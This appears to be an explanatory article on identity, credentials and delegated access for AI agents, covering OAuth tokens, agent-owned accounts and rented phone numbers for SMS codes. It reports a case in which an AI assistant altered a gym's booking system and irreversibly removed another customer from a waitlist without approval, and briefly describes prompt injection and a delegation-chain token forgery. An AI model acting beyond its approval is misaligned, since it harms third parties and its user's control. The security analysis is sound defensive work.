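# Giving AI agents their own phone numbers, accounts and credentials

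## What it means for an AI agent to have an identity of its own

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to take many steps towards a goal, with tools such as a web browser, an email inbox or a code editor. Much of that work happens on websites, most of which are designed for people with logins. Suppose someone tells an agent to book travel to a conference in Lisbon. The agent compares prices and chooses a small regional airline that its *operator* (the person or organisation that runs the agent and answers for it) has never used. The airline sells only to registered customers. Its sign-up form has fields for a name, an email address, a password and a mobile number, and the site then texts a six-digit code to that number. The agent can fill in the form, but it has no inbox or phone of its own.

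That form combines several things that security engineers treat separately. The *account* is the record that the airline, or any other *service*, keeps for a customer. A *credential* is anything that proves the right to enter the account, such as a password, key, token, certificate or code. *Authentication* establishes who is trying to use the account, and *authorisation* determines what that party may do there, such as look at fares, spend money or cancel a booking. The *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines authentication as proof that someone possesses and controls the authenticators tied to an account. The airline can check only possession and control, and from these it infers that the right customer is logging in. That inference is no more or less reliable when a program has the password.

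The texted number is a *one-time code*. At sign-up, it shows that the new customer can read messages sent to that phone. At later logins, a similar code can serve as a *second factor*, a proof in addition to the password. NIST recognises three types of factor (something you know, something you have, something you are), and multi-factor authentication requires at least two different types. An agent fits this scheme poorly. It has no body, so it can't use fingerprint or face recognition, and if one program both stores the password and reads the incoming texts, a thief who breaks into that program gets both proofs.

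The email address and phone number are also the account's *recovery channels*, which someone who has lost the password can use to set a new one. Whoever controls them can usually gain control of the account, so it matters whose email address and phone number the account uses.

### Accounts for software before agents

Programs have logged in to other programs for decades. Accounts and credentials that belong to software are usually called *non-human identities*. *Identity Management Day*, an explainer from the security trade fair Infosecurity Europe, lists the common kinds. A service account lets an application run automated jobs or open a database. An API key is a secret string that a program sends with each request to another company's API (application programming interface), the set of commands that a service offers to software. A certificate is a signed file with which a server or device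 proves what it is. In company networks, non-human identities already outnumber human logins many times over. Developers often create these identities in a hurry, leave them undocumented and forget to switch them off.

API keys were never very good proofs of identity. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agents and identity, points out that anyone who gets hold of a key can use it. Organisations could accept this partly because the program using the key did the same thing every night, so if the payroll script suddenly started to read source code, something was wrong.

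Agents lack that predictability. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 security papers, attributes the difference to who decides the workflow. The developer largely fixes it in advance in ordinary software, whereas in the most flexible agents the model determines it along the way, based on the task and what it has read so far. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber-intelligence agency, highlighted a case reported by ABC News in August 2026, in which an AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. This achieved what the user had asked for, but the user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it. A scheduled script with the same access would have attempted only the booking written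 into its code.

An agent also acts on what it reads. When it compares hotels, it reads pages written by strangers, and the model receives those pages as text, just as it receives its operator's instructions. In *prompt injection*, an attacker exploits this by planting text worded so that an agent reading it will treat it as an order. Kim and colleagues single out web agents as particularly exposed. Older programs have injection flaws too, but a sentence of plain English in a hotel review doesn't harm them.

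*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards and gaps, stresses that anyone with a model's files can run many copies of it at once. The payroll script and its API key can be copied just as easily, so copying is a weak way to distinguish agents from ordinary software. But copies of an agent do not behave alike, because the same model can produce different outputs from the same input. A service that has watched one copy behave well has learned little about the next one.

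An administrator who sets up a service account knows which systems it should have access to, but an agent may need a service nobody anticipated, such as an unfamiliar airline. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, describes the problem of a user who must grant permission for a service they "may not have known existed moments before". Fixed roles are poorly suited to this. Infosecurity Europe gives the example of an agent that needs a financial system on Tuesday and a source-code repository on Wednesday. A role defined in advance will either block the agent or give it far more access than it needs on any one day.

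Sources disagree about how much new machinery this requires. NIST traces much of the trouble to old bad habits, such as sharing passwords and issuing keys that never expire, and wants operators to start from existing standards. Otsuka and colleagues want identity systems for agents "designed from first principles". The disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Otsuka and colleagues grant that OAuth, the common standard for giving an app limited access to an account, handles a single handover from user to agent well, and South finds existing tools adequate for an agent that works inside one company while its user is present. Problems arise when an agent crosses from one organisation to another or acts long after the user has left, and a booking on the open web can easily involve both. Official US guidance is unfinished. The project page for *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*,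 from NIST's cybersecurity centre, NCCoE, lists the work as open for comments ("SI", for superintelligence, is the centre's term for AI).

### Three ways past the login page

With a *borrowed login*, the agent signs in with a person's own username and password. For example, a traveller gives the agent the password to their airline account, and the agent books from that account. To the airline, the booking appears to come from the traveller. South considers it nearly impossible to tell the actions of an agent that works through a browser from the user's. NIST reports that giving agents one's credentials has become common, and calls credential sharing a bad idea in all contexts because it makes it harder to tell who did what.

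With *delegated access*, the agent holds a limited permission that the person can withdraw. If the agent needs to know when a traveller is free, the traveller approves a request on the calendar provider's own page, and the provider issues a token, a string of data that lets the agent read the calendar and do nothing else. The agent never receives the password. In the form that South recommends, the token identifies both the user who gave permission and the agent that acts on it, so the provider can log both. Many current systems instead log the agent's request as if the user had made it.

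Delegation works only if the service supports it, and a small airline with a plain sign-up form may well not. The operator can then open an *agent-owned account*, which has its own login and contact details. AgentPhone, a company that supplies phone numbers for agents, even addresses its sign-up instructions to the agent. The agent submits its operator's email address, and AgentPhone emails a six-digit code there. The operator passes the code to the agent, which sends it back and receives a US phone number and an API key. The company suggests uses such as signing up for other services and receiving their one-time codes. With such a number and an inbox, the agent could fill in the airline's form without using the traveller's own phone or email, though the airline may not want an agent as a customer.

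An agent might use all three arrangements for one trip, reading the calendar with delegated access, paying a hotel chain through the traveller's borrowed login, and holding its own account with the airline. It is therefore more useful to choose an arrangement for each service than for each agent. An agent's own identity can also be tied to someone else's. NIST wants agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, but bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them.

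### Four things that "identity" can mean

"The agent" can mean more than one thing. Otsuka and colleagues separate four kinds of non-human identity because, they argue, people who confuse them pick the wrong tools.

| Kind of identity | What it consists of | Typical evidence | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained weights, the architecture and the training history | A model card, or a hash (digital fingerprint) of the weights | Until retraining |
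| Configured agent | A system prompt (standing instructions), a persona, a set of tools, assigned credentials | An agent card, or a hash of the system prompt | A session or task |
| Running process | One particular execution on one particular machine | A short-lived certificate | Ephemeral |
| Delegated grant | Authority that comes from a person or organisation | An access token | The terms of the grant |

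Suppose the operator runs the same booking agent for forty travellers at once. There is then one model (which thousands of unrelated agents may also use), one configured agent, forty running processes, and forty grants, one from each traveller. As Otsuka and colleagues acknowledge, the grant differs from the other three because it describes what an entity may do on someone's behalf, and any of the other three can hold it. A borrowed login is not on the list because it identifies a human to the service.

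A phone number attaches to the configured agent. Otsuka and colleagues place "externally assigned credentials" at that level, meaning credentials that the operator can revoke, replace or share. The operator can do the same with a phone number. Vendors also assign numbers to configured agents. AgentPhone assigns each number to an "agent" consisting of a name, a voice, a system prompt and a choice of model tier. Fish Audio, which sells voice agents, binds each number to at most one agent.

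This limits what a texted code can prove. The operator can rewrite the system prompt or switch to another model tier and keep the number, or give the number to a different agent. If all forty processes use one number, their codes arrive in the same list of messages, and any process with the key can read them. So when the airline texts a code and gets it back, it learns that somebody or something with access to that number read the message. It does not learn which model or which of the forty processes read it, or whether the traveller agreed to the purchase.

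An agent and its phone number also have different lifetimes. Under the classification above, a configured agent may last no longer than a session or task, but AgentPhone rents numbers by the month, so an operator can easily end up with a working number, and accounts that depend on it, after the agent that used them is gone.

### Who owns an agent-owned account

"Agent-owned" describes who uses an account, but the operator owns it. The vendors' own arrangements make this fairly clear. echo.win's help page *Phone Numbers* explains that a number stays the property of the customer's parent account and is only "functionally assigned" to an agent. AgentPhone ties every account to a human's email address.

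In law, an AI agent has no personhood, so it cannot be a party to the airline's terms or a defendant if the fare goes unpaid. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert panel on how English law applies to new technology, published its final statement on liability for AI harms. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, the statement starts from the premise that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot themselves be liable, so responsibility has to fall on someone else. Some US states, including Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024), have written the premise into statute. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) criticises such laws as premature because they permanently close a question that research on AI cognition has not settled. That criticism concerns what AI systems might become and does not affect who holds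 an airline account today.

It is less clear which person or company pays when something goes wrong. Otsuka and colleagues say that no jurisdiction has established a liability framework for autonomous agents, while the Taskforce concluded that English law can generally deal with harms from AI without a special regime. Both can be right, because general law still applies where there is no law specific to agents. If the agent buys a non-refundable ticket for the wrong week, the airline will hold the person or company behind the account responsible. Whether that operator can recover the money from the agent's developer will depend on the contract between them and on what went wrong.

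## Choosing between the user's login, delegated access and the agent's own account

An operator can compare the three arrangements on five points: what the service's log shows, how much an intruder could reach through the agent, how to withdraw access, whether the service permits the arrangement, and who pays and answers for mistakes. An agent using a borrowed login or its own account signs in through the ordinary login page. Delegated access uses a separate mechanism, and its merits depend heavily on how each service has implemented it.

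### How a person delegates access

Most delegated access on the web runs on OAuth, which involves four parties: the person, the agent, an *authorisation server* that issues permissions, and the service that holds the data. A calendar provider usually runs its own authorisation server. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, describe the sequence for agents:

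1. The agent's software sends the person's browser to the authorisation server with a request for a particular permission, such as reading a calendar.
2. The person logs in there, preferably with a passkey or another method that resists phishing, and approves or refuses.
3. After an approval, the server sends the agent a temporary authorisation code through the browser.
4. The agent returns the code and proves its own identity with its own credential. The server then issues an access token.
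5. The agent attaches the token to each request, and the calendar service checks it before answering.

The token has a *scope*, which lists what the holder may do, and an expiry time. The service enforces both, so the limits hold even when the agent misbehaves. For example, if the scope covers only reading, an agent that follows a planted instruction to delete a meeting still can't delete it. An operator could instead write the limits into the agent's instructions, but *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) argues that plain-language instructions are too ambiguous and too easy to subvert to be the only control.

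### Naming the agent

An OAuth token does not necessarily name the agent. The usual way to include it comes from Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the IETF standard numbered RFC 8693. The agent sends the authorisation server two tokens, one that identifies the person and one that identifies the agent, and gets back a single token that can name both. Suppose an employee called Ruth lets an assistant read her calendar. The contents of the token might look like this:

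```
{
  "iss": "calendar-login",
  "aud": "calendar-service",
  "sub": "ruth",
  "act": { "sub": "ruths-assistant" },
  "scope": "calendar.read",
  "exp": 1796482800
}
```

The first two lines name the server that issued the token and the service that should accept it. The "sub" (subject) field identifies the person whose authority the agent is using, and "act" (actor) identifies the agent. The expiry time, given in seconds since the start of 1970, is 3 p.m. UTC on 5 December 2026.

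Without the "act" line, the token would be what Jones and colleagues call an *impersonation* token. The assistant could still only read the calendar, and only until three o'clock, but the calendar service could not distinguish its requests from Ruth's. An impersonation token is safer than a borrowed login because it has limits, but it is just as useless for working out afterwards who did what. An agent that sends only the person's token can get only an impersonation token. An agent that also sends its own token may still get one, because the standard lets the authorisation server decide whether to name both parties. Operators can find out which kind they get by making a test request and checking the service's log.

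The newer drafts differ on where to put the agent's name. Kasselman and colleagues put it in the OAuth token's "client_id", which identifies the application that registered with the authorisation server. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, objects that many agents may share one registration. If a vendor registers once and then runs assistants for a thousand customers, the "client_id" identifies the vendor's application but not the assistant that made the request. McGuinness would keep "act" for the agent, require it to include who assigned the agent's name, and recommend a label that marks the actor as an AI agent. That seems right for vendors of this kind, but a company that registers each of its agents separately can use the simpler scheme. McGuinness leaves it to each deployment's policy whether a particular agent may act for a particular person.

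South and colleagues propose giving the service more than a name. The user registers the agent with a login provider and then signs a *delegation token*. This refers to two other tokens, an ordinary one that describes the user and a new one that describes the agent, including its capabilities and known limitations if the operator supplies them. They imagine a doctor whose text-only agent uses a telemedicine portal with basic credentials that don't state its limitations. The portal gives the agent a specialist's video assessment, which it can't process, so it produces a diagnosis from the text alone, and the doctor overlooks the agent's caveat. If the portal had been told the agent's limitations, it could have asked a human to review the video. This helps only if services read and act on the extra information, and a small airline has little reason to be among the first to do so.

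### Comparing the arrangements

When an agent uses a person's login, the service's log shows only the person's name. Delegated access can add the agent's name, if the token contains both names and the service records them. Kasselman and colleagues would require every log entry to include the agent, the person, the resource, the action, the decision and the time. An agent's own account reliably identifies the agent, but if the agent works for several employees, the operator has to record which of them made each request because the service doesn't. Otsuka and colleagues report that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, and that the rest run them on shared API keys (45.6%) or on credentials inherited from humans.

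An intruder who takes over an agent can do whatever the agent can do, and Kim and colleagues note that the potential damage grows with the agent's access to sensitive data. A borrowed login exposes the whole account, usually including the settings page for changing the password and recovery channels. A delegated token exposes only what its scope covers. However, in *Credential Delegation for AI Agents*, another IETF draft, Sweeney (2026) complains that ordinary OAuth scopes are too coarse to grant permission to read one file in one folder until a set time, rather than permission to use Google Drive. An agent-owned account exposes its own contents and anything people have shared with it. Under any of these arrangements, it is better to keep the card number away from the model. South and colleagues would have the booking service store the card and enforce a spending limit.

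Narrowing the scope of delegated access doesn't help if the agent's answers reach people other than the user who granted it. South's white paper for the OpenID Foundation gives the example of a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a company chat channel. The agent has the officer's permissions, so it could disclose salaries to members who aren't allowed to see them. There is no standard way to limit an agent to what every member of a channel is allowed to see. Administrators can already give the agent its own account with access only to documents the whole channel may read, though this is a blunter solution.

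To end a borrowed login, the person changes the password, closes all open sessions and signs in again on every device. To end delegated access, the person revokes one permission and keeps the password, though an access token that a service checks locally can keep working for a while afterwards. Access tokens often expire within the hour, but the server can also issue a *refresh token*, which lets the agent fetch new access tokens while the person is away. A thief who steals only the access token can use it until it expires, whereas the permission behind it may last until someone revokes it. To end an agent-owned account, the operator disables it. Nobody else loses access, but the operator has to move any bookings and messages in the account elsewhere.

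A service's rules can settle the choice regardless of other considerations. Some services, including banks, don't allow an agent to use the user's login. Delegated access works only if the service runs or accepts an authorisation server and offers a suitable scope. An agent can have its own account only if the service's terms allow agents as customers.

A person or company is responsible for an agent's mistakes under every arrangement, so the choice affects the evidence more than the liability. A traveller who lent the agent a login and wants to dispute a ticket has to contest a log that records the traveller as the buyer. With delegated access, the scope records what the person approved, and payment standards are starting to make that record more specific. South describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which turns the user's instruction into a signed "intent mandate" and approval of a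 particular purchase into a signed "cart mandate". If the agent buys a ticket for the wrong week, the parties can compare the two mandates. For pre-authorised tasks, the agent may produce the cart mandate itself, but only if the purchase exactly meets the conditions of the intent mandate. With an agent-owned account, the operator is the customer and gets the bill. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes tying each agent's actions cryptographically to a responsible human for a limited period, so that the owner can't later disown them. This would prove who authorised the agent, but not whether the owner or the developer was at fault for a bad booking.

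### When agents delegate to other agents

Delegation becomes harder once the agent hands part of the work to another agent. Suppose Ruth's assistant passes the flight search to a specialist agent, which passes the payment to a third. Each handover should narrow the permissions Ruth approved, or at least not widen them. Security engineers call this *scope attenuation*. The payment agent should be able to pay for one flight but have no access to her calendar.

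The token-exchange standard, by Jones and colleagues, can record such a chain by nesting one "act" field inside another, with the current agent outermost. Services must base access decisions only on the token's top-level fields and the current agent, and the names of earlier agents are "informational only". The standard doesn't require each agent in the chain to have narrower access than the one before it.

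The history can also be false. Sweeney describes a weakness that researchers disclosed to the IETF's OAuth group in February 2026. A compromised agent in the middle of a chain pairs the token identifying the person in one delegation with the token identifying the agent in another, and submits both. The authorisation server may then issue a correctly signed token for a delegation that never happened. The standard defines an optional field in the person's token, "may_act", that identifies who may act for that person. A server could refuse some mismatched pairs by checking this field, but the standard doesn't require this check.

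According to Otsuka and colleagues, no widely deployed token format lets a service verify a whole chain of delegation back to the person. Even with such a format, services would have no shared vocabulary for comparing scopes. An airline's "manage itinerary" may be broader or narrower than a travel agency's "book trip", and a program can't tell which from the names.

South outlines two ways to narrow permissions along a chain. In the first, each agent requests a weaker token from a central authorisation server and passes it on. The server can apply one policy throughout and revoke tokens more easily, but every handover has to wait for it. In the second, any holder can add restrictions to the token without contacting anyone, as with the *macaroon* and *biscuit* formats. This suits agents from different companies that meet mid-task, but it makes revocation difficult because the person who revokes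 the first token may have no immediate way to reach copies further down the chain. The token-exchange standard has a similar problem, since it doesn't firmly link the new token to the old one or pass on revocations by default. South's suggestions include a shared system for services to notify one another of revocations, and tokens that work only a fixed number of times, which would limit the damage if revocation comes late.

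Standards writers have been busy since that paper appeared in October 2025. The IETF rechartered its OAuth group in June 2026 to cover agents that act for users, and Sweeney counts several dozen individual drafts on agent identity or delegation. By September another IETF group had adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with a version of its own. That draft mostly explains how to combine existing standards. Others address the chain directly:

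- Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, add a "delegation_chain" field that a service can verify cryptographically from end to end.
- Sweeney puts a central server into every handover. It refuses any permission that isn't strictly narrower than the previous one, issues a signed receipt for each step, and cancels all later tokens when the person revokes the first.
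- A further specification, which the IETF approved for publication in 2026, carries the person's identity from one organisation's systems to another's. As Sweeney points out, it does not limit what each agent along the way may do.

Sweeney's version does the most, but it requires a server that every agent has to consult. That server holds everyone's credentials, which makes it an attractive target. With any of the drafts, an airline has to support the format before a traveller's agents can benefit from it.

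Better formats would still leave some problems. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, observes that cryptography can stop later handovers from expanding a permission, but that a model may have chosen the original scope. If the model requested too much access, the excess passes down the chain. Shared agents also complicate revocation: if Ruth's assistant and a colleague's assistant use the same flight-search agent, Ruth's revocation should not cut off the colleague. The survey describes a system called VERA that revokes a single link and lets the shared agent continue as long as another valid path leads to it. Until services support something like this, operators do best to keep all their sub-agents inside one organisation, where one authorisation server can issue and cancel every token.

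### Too many requests to approve

Delegated access relies on people reading what they approve, and people who receive too many requests stop reading them. South imagines a marketing analyst who tells an agent to move an advertising budget towards whatever attracts the most clicks. The agent turns this instruction into hundreds of API calls within seconds. The analyst can't review them all and, if asked to approve each one, will soon do so by reflex. The approvals then give no protection, but in the log they still look like the analyst's considered decisions.

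One option is to approve limits in advance. The analyst or an administrator sets a maximum budget and a list of permitted campaigns, and the service rejects anything outside them. Another is to approve the goal and let software work out the permissions. South and colleagues sketch how this could work with files. A user writes that the agent may change one project's folders but not the financial ones, a model translates this into formal rules, the user checks them, and ordinary software enforces them. They leave the reliability of the translation to future work and concede that formal policies can become long and complex. A user who can't understand the rules will again approve by reflex, though once per project instead of hundreds of times a day.

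A third reply is to interrupt people only for unusual or risky actions. South recommends a protocol called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) for this. The agent sends its request to the login provider, the provider sends a prompt to the person's phone, and the agent receives a token only if the person agrees, which may be hours later. Otsuka and colleagues object that such approvals can't keep up with autonomous agents. That is a decisive objection to asking about every action, but a weaker one to South's proposal, which lets routine actions go through automatically. Someone still has to define "routine", and South and colleagues acknowledge that too narrow a definition brings back the flood of prompts, while too broad a definition lets a critical action slip through. Kasselman and colleagues admit that CIBA also fits awkwardly when the need for confirmation arises in the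 middle of a task. They add that a click on "OK" in the agent's own window must not count as permission unless the authorisation server has confirmed it.

Limits set in advance look like the most dependable of the three, because people only have to think about them once and the service enforces them however persuasive the agent or its attacker is. But they can miss harmful combinations of permitted actions. An agent may be allowed to read a confidential message and to write to an outsider, yet doing one after the other can leak the message. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system called Bounded Agents that addresses this by keeping a history of the session and rejecting prohibited combinations of actions.

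### One employee, three arrangements

Suppose Ruth wants her assistant to manage her calendar, email and travel bookings, which are three accounts with separate passwords. For the Lisbon trip, the assistant makes four requests that the services log: it reads her calendar, emails the conference organisers, books a flight and adds the flight to the calendar.

| | Borrowed logins | Delegated access | Agent-owned accounts |
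|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's accounts exposed | 3 in full | 3 in part | 1 in part (the calendar she shares) |
| Agent's own accounts exposed | None | None | 3 in full |
| Log entries that name the agent | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 if every service names the actor, 0 if none does | 4 of 4 |
| Steps to cut the agent off | 6 (change 3 passwords, close sessions on 3 accounts) | 3 (revoke 3 permissions) | 4 (disable 3 accounts, end 1 calendar share) |

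Lending the email login is riskier than the first row shows. Ruth probably uses her mailbox to recover her other accounts, so an intruder could get into many more than these three. Delegated access carries less of this risk, but an assistant that manages email needs to read it, and an intruder with that permission can read reset links as they arrive. If the email provider can restrict the permission to certain folders, Ruth should use that option. If the assistant has its own accounts, its mailbox can reset only its own logins, but it can't tidy Ruth's inbox. She would have to forward the messages she wants it to handle.

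If the employer uses one company login for all three accounts, the six steps for borrowed logins could shrink to two, but anyone who steals that password can get into all three. A single login could also reduce the three revocations to one, provided that all three services act on revocation notices from the login provider.

A mix of options suits Ruth better than any single one. The assistant could use delegated access for her calendar, where the scopes are fairly narrow and it needs to see her existing appointments. It could use its own email address to write to organisers and receive booking confirmations. For travel, it could use delegated access if the booking site offers it, and otherwise its own account and a card with a low limit. It would have no access to her inbox, the most sensitive of the three accounts, and would see only the messages she forwards.

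### A rule for choosing

For each service, the operator can work down a short list:

1. If the service offers delegated access with a scope close to what the task needs, use it, and check that the log names the agent.
2. If it doesn't, and the agent can do the task without the person's existing data at that service, open an agent-owned account, provided the terms allow it.
3. Otherwise, let the person carry out that step. Lend the login only for accounts where the worst outcome would be a nuisance, and use a credential broker (software that fills in the password without showing it to the model).

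Delegation comes first because at its best it records both the user's and the agent's names, limits the damage the agent can do and is quick to cancel. The rule helps little when a service supports neither delegation nor accounts for agents. If the regional airline has only a plain sign-up form and bars automated customers, the assistant can find the flight and prepare the details, but Ruth has to book it. Without delegation, she also has to handle anything already in her account, because an agent-owned account can't, for example, cancel a flight she booked last week under her own login.

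The rule also fits poorly when work belongs to an organisation, because it assumes a person who delegates. South gives the example of an agent that spends weeks setting up a new employee, ordering equipment, creating accounts and enrolling the employee in benefits. If the agent's access depends on one manager's permission, the work may stop when that manager leaves. Such an agent needs its own authority, which OAuth can provide through a variant in which the agent authenticates as itself and the token doesn't identify a person.

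The rule also fails without anyone noticing if the agent has a second way into the account. Ruth may approve a token that only lets the assistant read her calendar, and then let it work in a browser where she is already logged in. The assistant can do anything she can through the browser, so the token's limits make no difference.

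## Giving an agent a phone number and letting it receive SMS codes

If Ruth's assistant opens its own account with the regional airline, the sign-up form will ask for a mobile number. Several companies now rent out numbers for AI agents to use. The agent has no handset, so the company receives its texts, stores them and lets the agent read them over the internet.

### How a code reaches the agent

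1. The operator or the agent requests a number, and the provider assigns one to the operator's account.
2. The agent types the number into the airline's form.
3. The airline generates a code and texts it to the number. The phone network delivers the text to the provider.
4. The provider stores the text in an inbox for that number.
5. The agent's software opens the inbox with an API key and picks out the digits, and the agent enters them in the form.

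SMS delivery takes 2 to 10 seconds, according to Ravi's *Phone & SMS*, a guide from a company that sells agents a phone number, an inbox and a password vault. The guide suggests waiting five seconds and then searching the unread texts for a run of four to eight digits. With AgentCall, a competitor, the agent doesn't have to check repeatedly. Fox's *AgentCall* describes a single request that the company's server holds open for up to a minute and answers when a code arrives, with the digits already separated from the message. The agent has plenty of time, since NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US government's standard for logins, allow ten minutes to enter a code.

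If the operator passes only the digits to the model, the model also can't read other texts that strangers send to the number. The companies that carry the code can still see it. *The Promise of Phone Number Silent Authentication APIs* (Singh, Naveh and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Meta, describes texts that pass through several intermediaries without encryption. Some of these companies run outdated equipment, store the codes and leak them. Renting a number adds another company that stores codes and another key that a thief can use to read them.

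### Types of number and what they cost

An *internet-based number* (or VoIP number, for "voice over internet protocol") exists only in a provider's system, and the provider can create one in seconds. A *mobile number on a SIM* depends on a physical chip whose secret key identifies the subscriber to a mobile network. A provider that rents such a number to an agent keeps the SIM in its own equipment and forwards the texts. A *short-term rental* can use either type of number, but the customer keeps it only long enough to receive a code.

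AgentCall rents US numbers at monthly prices of $2 for local, $3 for mobile, $4 for toll-free and $8 for SIM-based numbers. Only customers on its Pro plan can rent the SIM-based ones. AgentPhone, a two-person company founded in 2026, offers calls, SMS, WhatsApp and iMessage through one API, according to a profile by its investor, Y Combinator.

The shortest rentals last minutes. IT Business Net's *SV Number gives AI agents phone numbers to receive SMS verification codes* (2026), a company press release from October, describes numbers that customers rent from SV Number for 20 minutes. The agent chooses a country and a service to join, checks the price, orders a number and waits for the code. The number can't send texts or handle calls. SV Number returns the charge to the customer's balance if no text arrives, but doesn't guarantee that the service being joined will approve the account.

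A 20-minute number is a poor choice for an account the operator means to keep. Ravi's *Returning Login 2FA* describes an agent that receives a new code on the same number at each later login, and a password reset may need that number too. When the rental ends, the operator stops receiving these codes, and the number's next renter may receive them instead. An operator should keep a number for as long as any account depends on it.

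AgentPhone's founders argue that agents lack an identity without a phone number. Services treat phone numbers as evidence of identity mainly because most people have only one or two, so that evidence weakens as it becomes easier for software to rent numbers.

### Why services check the type of number

Many services look up a number's type before they text a code to it. Twilio, which supplies phone and messaging tools to developers, sells a lookup with four main results: mobile, landline, fixed VoIP and non-fixed VoIP. Fixed VoIP is tied to an address, like a home phone line from a cable company, while non-fixed VoIP works from anywhere. Twilio's *Line Type Intelligence* shows a sample lookup in which one of the company's own numbers comes back as non-fixed VoIP. Twilio lists blocking "high-risk" sign-ups from such numbers among the product's main uses. Sinch, another messaging company, sells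 a similar lookup to help services detect risky numbers.

Much of this screening is meant to stop bulk sign-ups. If a service accepts each number only once, someone who wants a thousand accounts to send spam or collect free trials needs a thousand numbers. Ordering that many internet-based numbers through an API is much easier than buying and managing a thousand SIM cards, so refusing non-fixed VoIP numbers makes abuse on this scale slower and more expensive.

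Services also want to avoid paying for texts that no customer needs. Singh and colleagues describe fraudsters who have codes sent to premium-rate numbers, or who inflate traffic to collect part of the fee. The service pays for each text, even if nobody completes the sign-up. A lookup lets the service reject a suspicious number before sending a text.

Line type is a crude test, though, because it doesn't show what the customer intends. An employer that wants one honest account for an agent can look just like a spammer. The test also flags people who just make their calls over the internet. The classifications can also be wrong, and Twilio's *Lookup Line Type Intelligence is now Generally Available* (2025) introduced a tool for correcting them after customers reported errors.

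Limiting accounts per phone targets bulk sign-ups more directly. NIST permits such limits but tells public-facing services not to stop people from sharing a device, such as a family phone. An operator that uses one number for forty agents could still exceed the limit.

If the airline refuses an agent's number, the operator should accept the refusal. The operator can ask whether the airline offers business accounts and, if it doesn't, leave the booking to Ruth.

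### What a texted code proves

A texted code was supposed to show that the person logging in had a particular phone as well as the password. NIST's guidelines define an *out-of-band device* as a physical device that the customer possesses and controls, and that the service reaches through a channel separate from the login. Both channels may end on the same device if it doesn't leak information between them without the customer's participation. The guidelines have the customer transfer the code from one channel to the other because this makes it more likely that they are actively taking part. But a correct code doesn't prove that the real subscriber is present (Vodafone, 2026).

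An agent that fetches and enters its own codes meets this requirement only if the agent counts as the customer. Ravi takes roughly that view, reasoning that the agent can legitimately receive the second factor because it has its own phone number and inbox. The code does reach the party the operator intended, but if the agent also has the password, the two factors are no longer separate.

A calculation with invented figures shows how much separation matters. Suppose an intruder has a 2% chance each year of getting Ruth's password and a 1% chance of getting control of her phone, and the two events are independent. The chance of both happening in the same year is 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, or 0.02%.

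Now suppose an agent holds the password and receives the codes, and an intruder has a 3% chance each year of taking over the agent. A single break-in would give the intruder both the password and the codes. The password and phone number could also be compromised separately, so the total annual risk is 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.0002, or about 3.02%. That is roughly 150 times the original 0.02%.

The same numbers can be used to compare other arrangements:

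| Arrangement | Yearly chance that an intruder gets everything needed to log in |
|---|---|
| Ruth keeps the password and the phone, with no agent involved | 0.02% |
| The agent has the password, and Ruth keeps the phone | 0.05% |
| The agent has the password and receives the codes | 3.02% |
| The agent has the password, and the service asks for no code | 4.94% |

The comparison depends on several assumptions:

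- **A compromised agent gives up both secrets.** This is realistic if the model or its software can read the password and the text inbox. It is less so if separate software holds one of them and the intruder can't reach it.
- **Ruth's password and phone fall independently.** Phishing often breaks this assumption, because a fake login page can collect the password and the code together and pass them to the real site at once. If that worked on Ruth in 0.5% of years, her own risk would be about 0.52%, and the agent's 3.02% would be only about six times higher.
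- **Two thefts in the same year count as a joint loss.** In practice, Ruth might change a password stolen in January before a thief gained control of her phone in October. This makes 0.02% slightly too high.
- **The intruder needs to log in.** An intruder who takes over an agent that is already logged in can use the open session without another code. Keeping the phone with Ruth therefore protects the account less than 0.05% suggests.

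The ratio of 150 shouldn't be taken as a measurement, but when one agent holds both secrets, the risk that someone gets both is at least the risk that someone takes over the agent, however rarely texts reach the wrong person. To get much below that, the operator has to keep one of the secrets where the agent can't access it. If Ruth keeps the phone, she has to pass on a code each time the airline asks for one. That is tolerable for a monthly login but tedious if the agent logs in every hour.

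### What the code still does

An SMS code sent to the agent still stops an attacker who has only the password, such as someone who found it in a leaked database. With the invented figures, turning on codes lowers the yearly risk from 4.94% to 3.02%. Guessing the code is impractical if the service follows NIST's guidelines, which require a single-use code of at least six digits and a limit on failed attempts. So the operator should turn on codes if the service offers nothing better, but shouldn't expect them to help if an attacker breaks into the agent.

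Requiring a code at sign-up also makes it more expensive to open accounts in bulk. If a service accepts each number only once, the AgentCall local numbers for a thousand accounts would cost $2,000 in the first month. A thousand email addresses would cost almost nothing. Cheaper and shorter rentals weaken this barrier, which is one reason services also check the type of number.

### NIST's position on texted codes

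The current version of NIST's guidelines on authentication is revision 4 of a document called SP 800-63B, published in July 2025. The guidelines apply to US federal agencies' online services, and many private companies also follow them. They allow texted codes, but reluctantly. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, a chapter of the guidelines, labels exactly one method "restricted", namely sending codes over the public telephone network by text or voice call. A service that uses this method must:

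- offer at least one unrestricted alternative that meets the same level of assurance;
- tell users about the security risks and the alternatives;
- address the extra risks to users in its own risk assessment;
- have a plan for moving to another method if NIST stops accepting this one.

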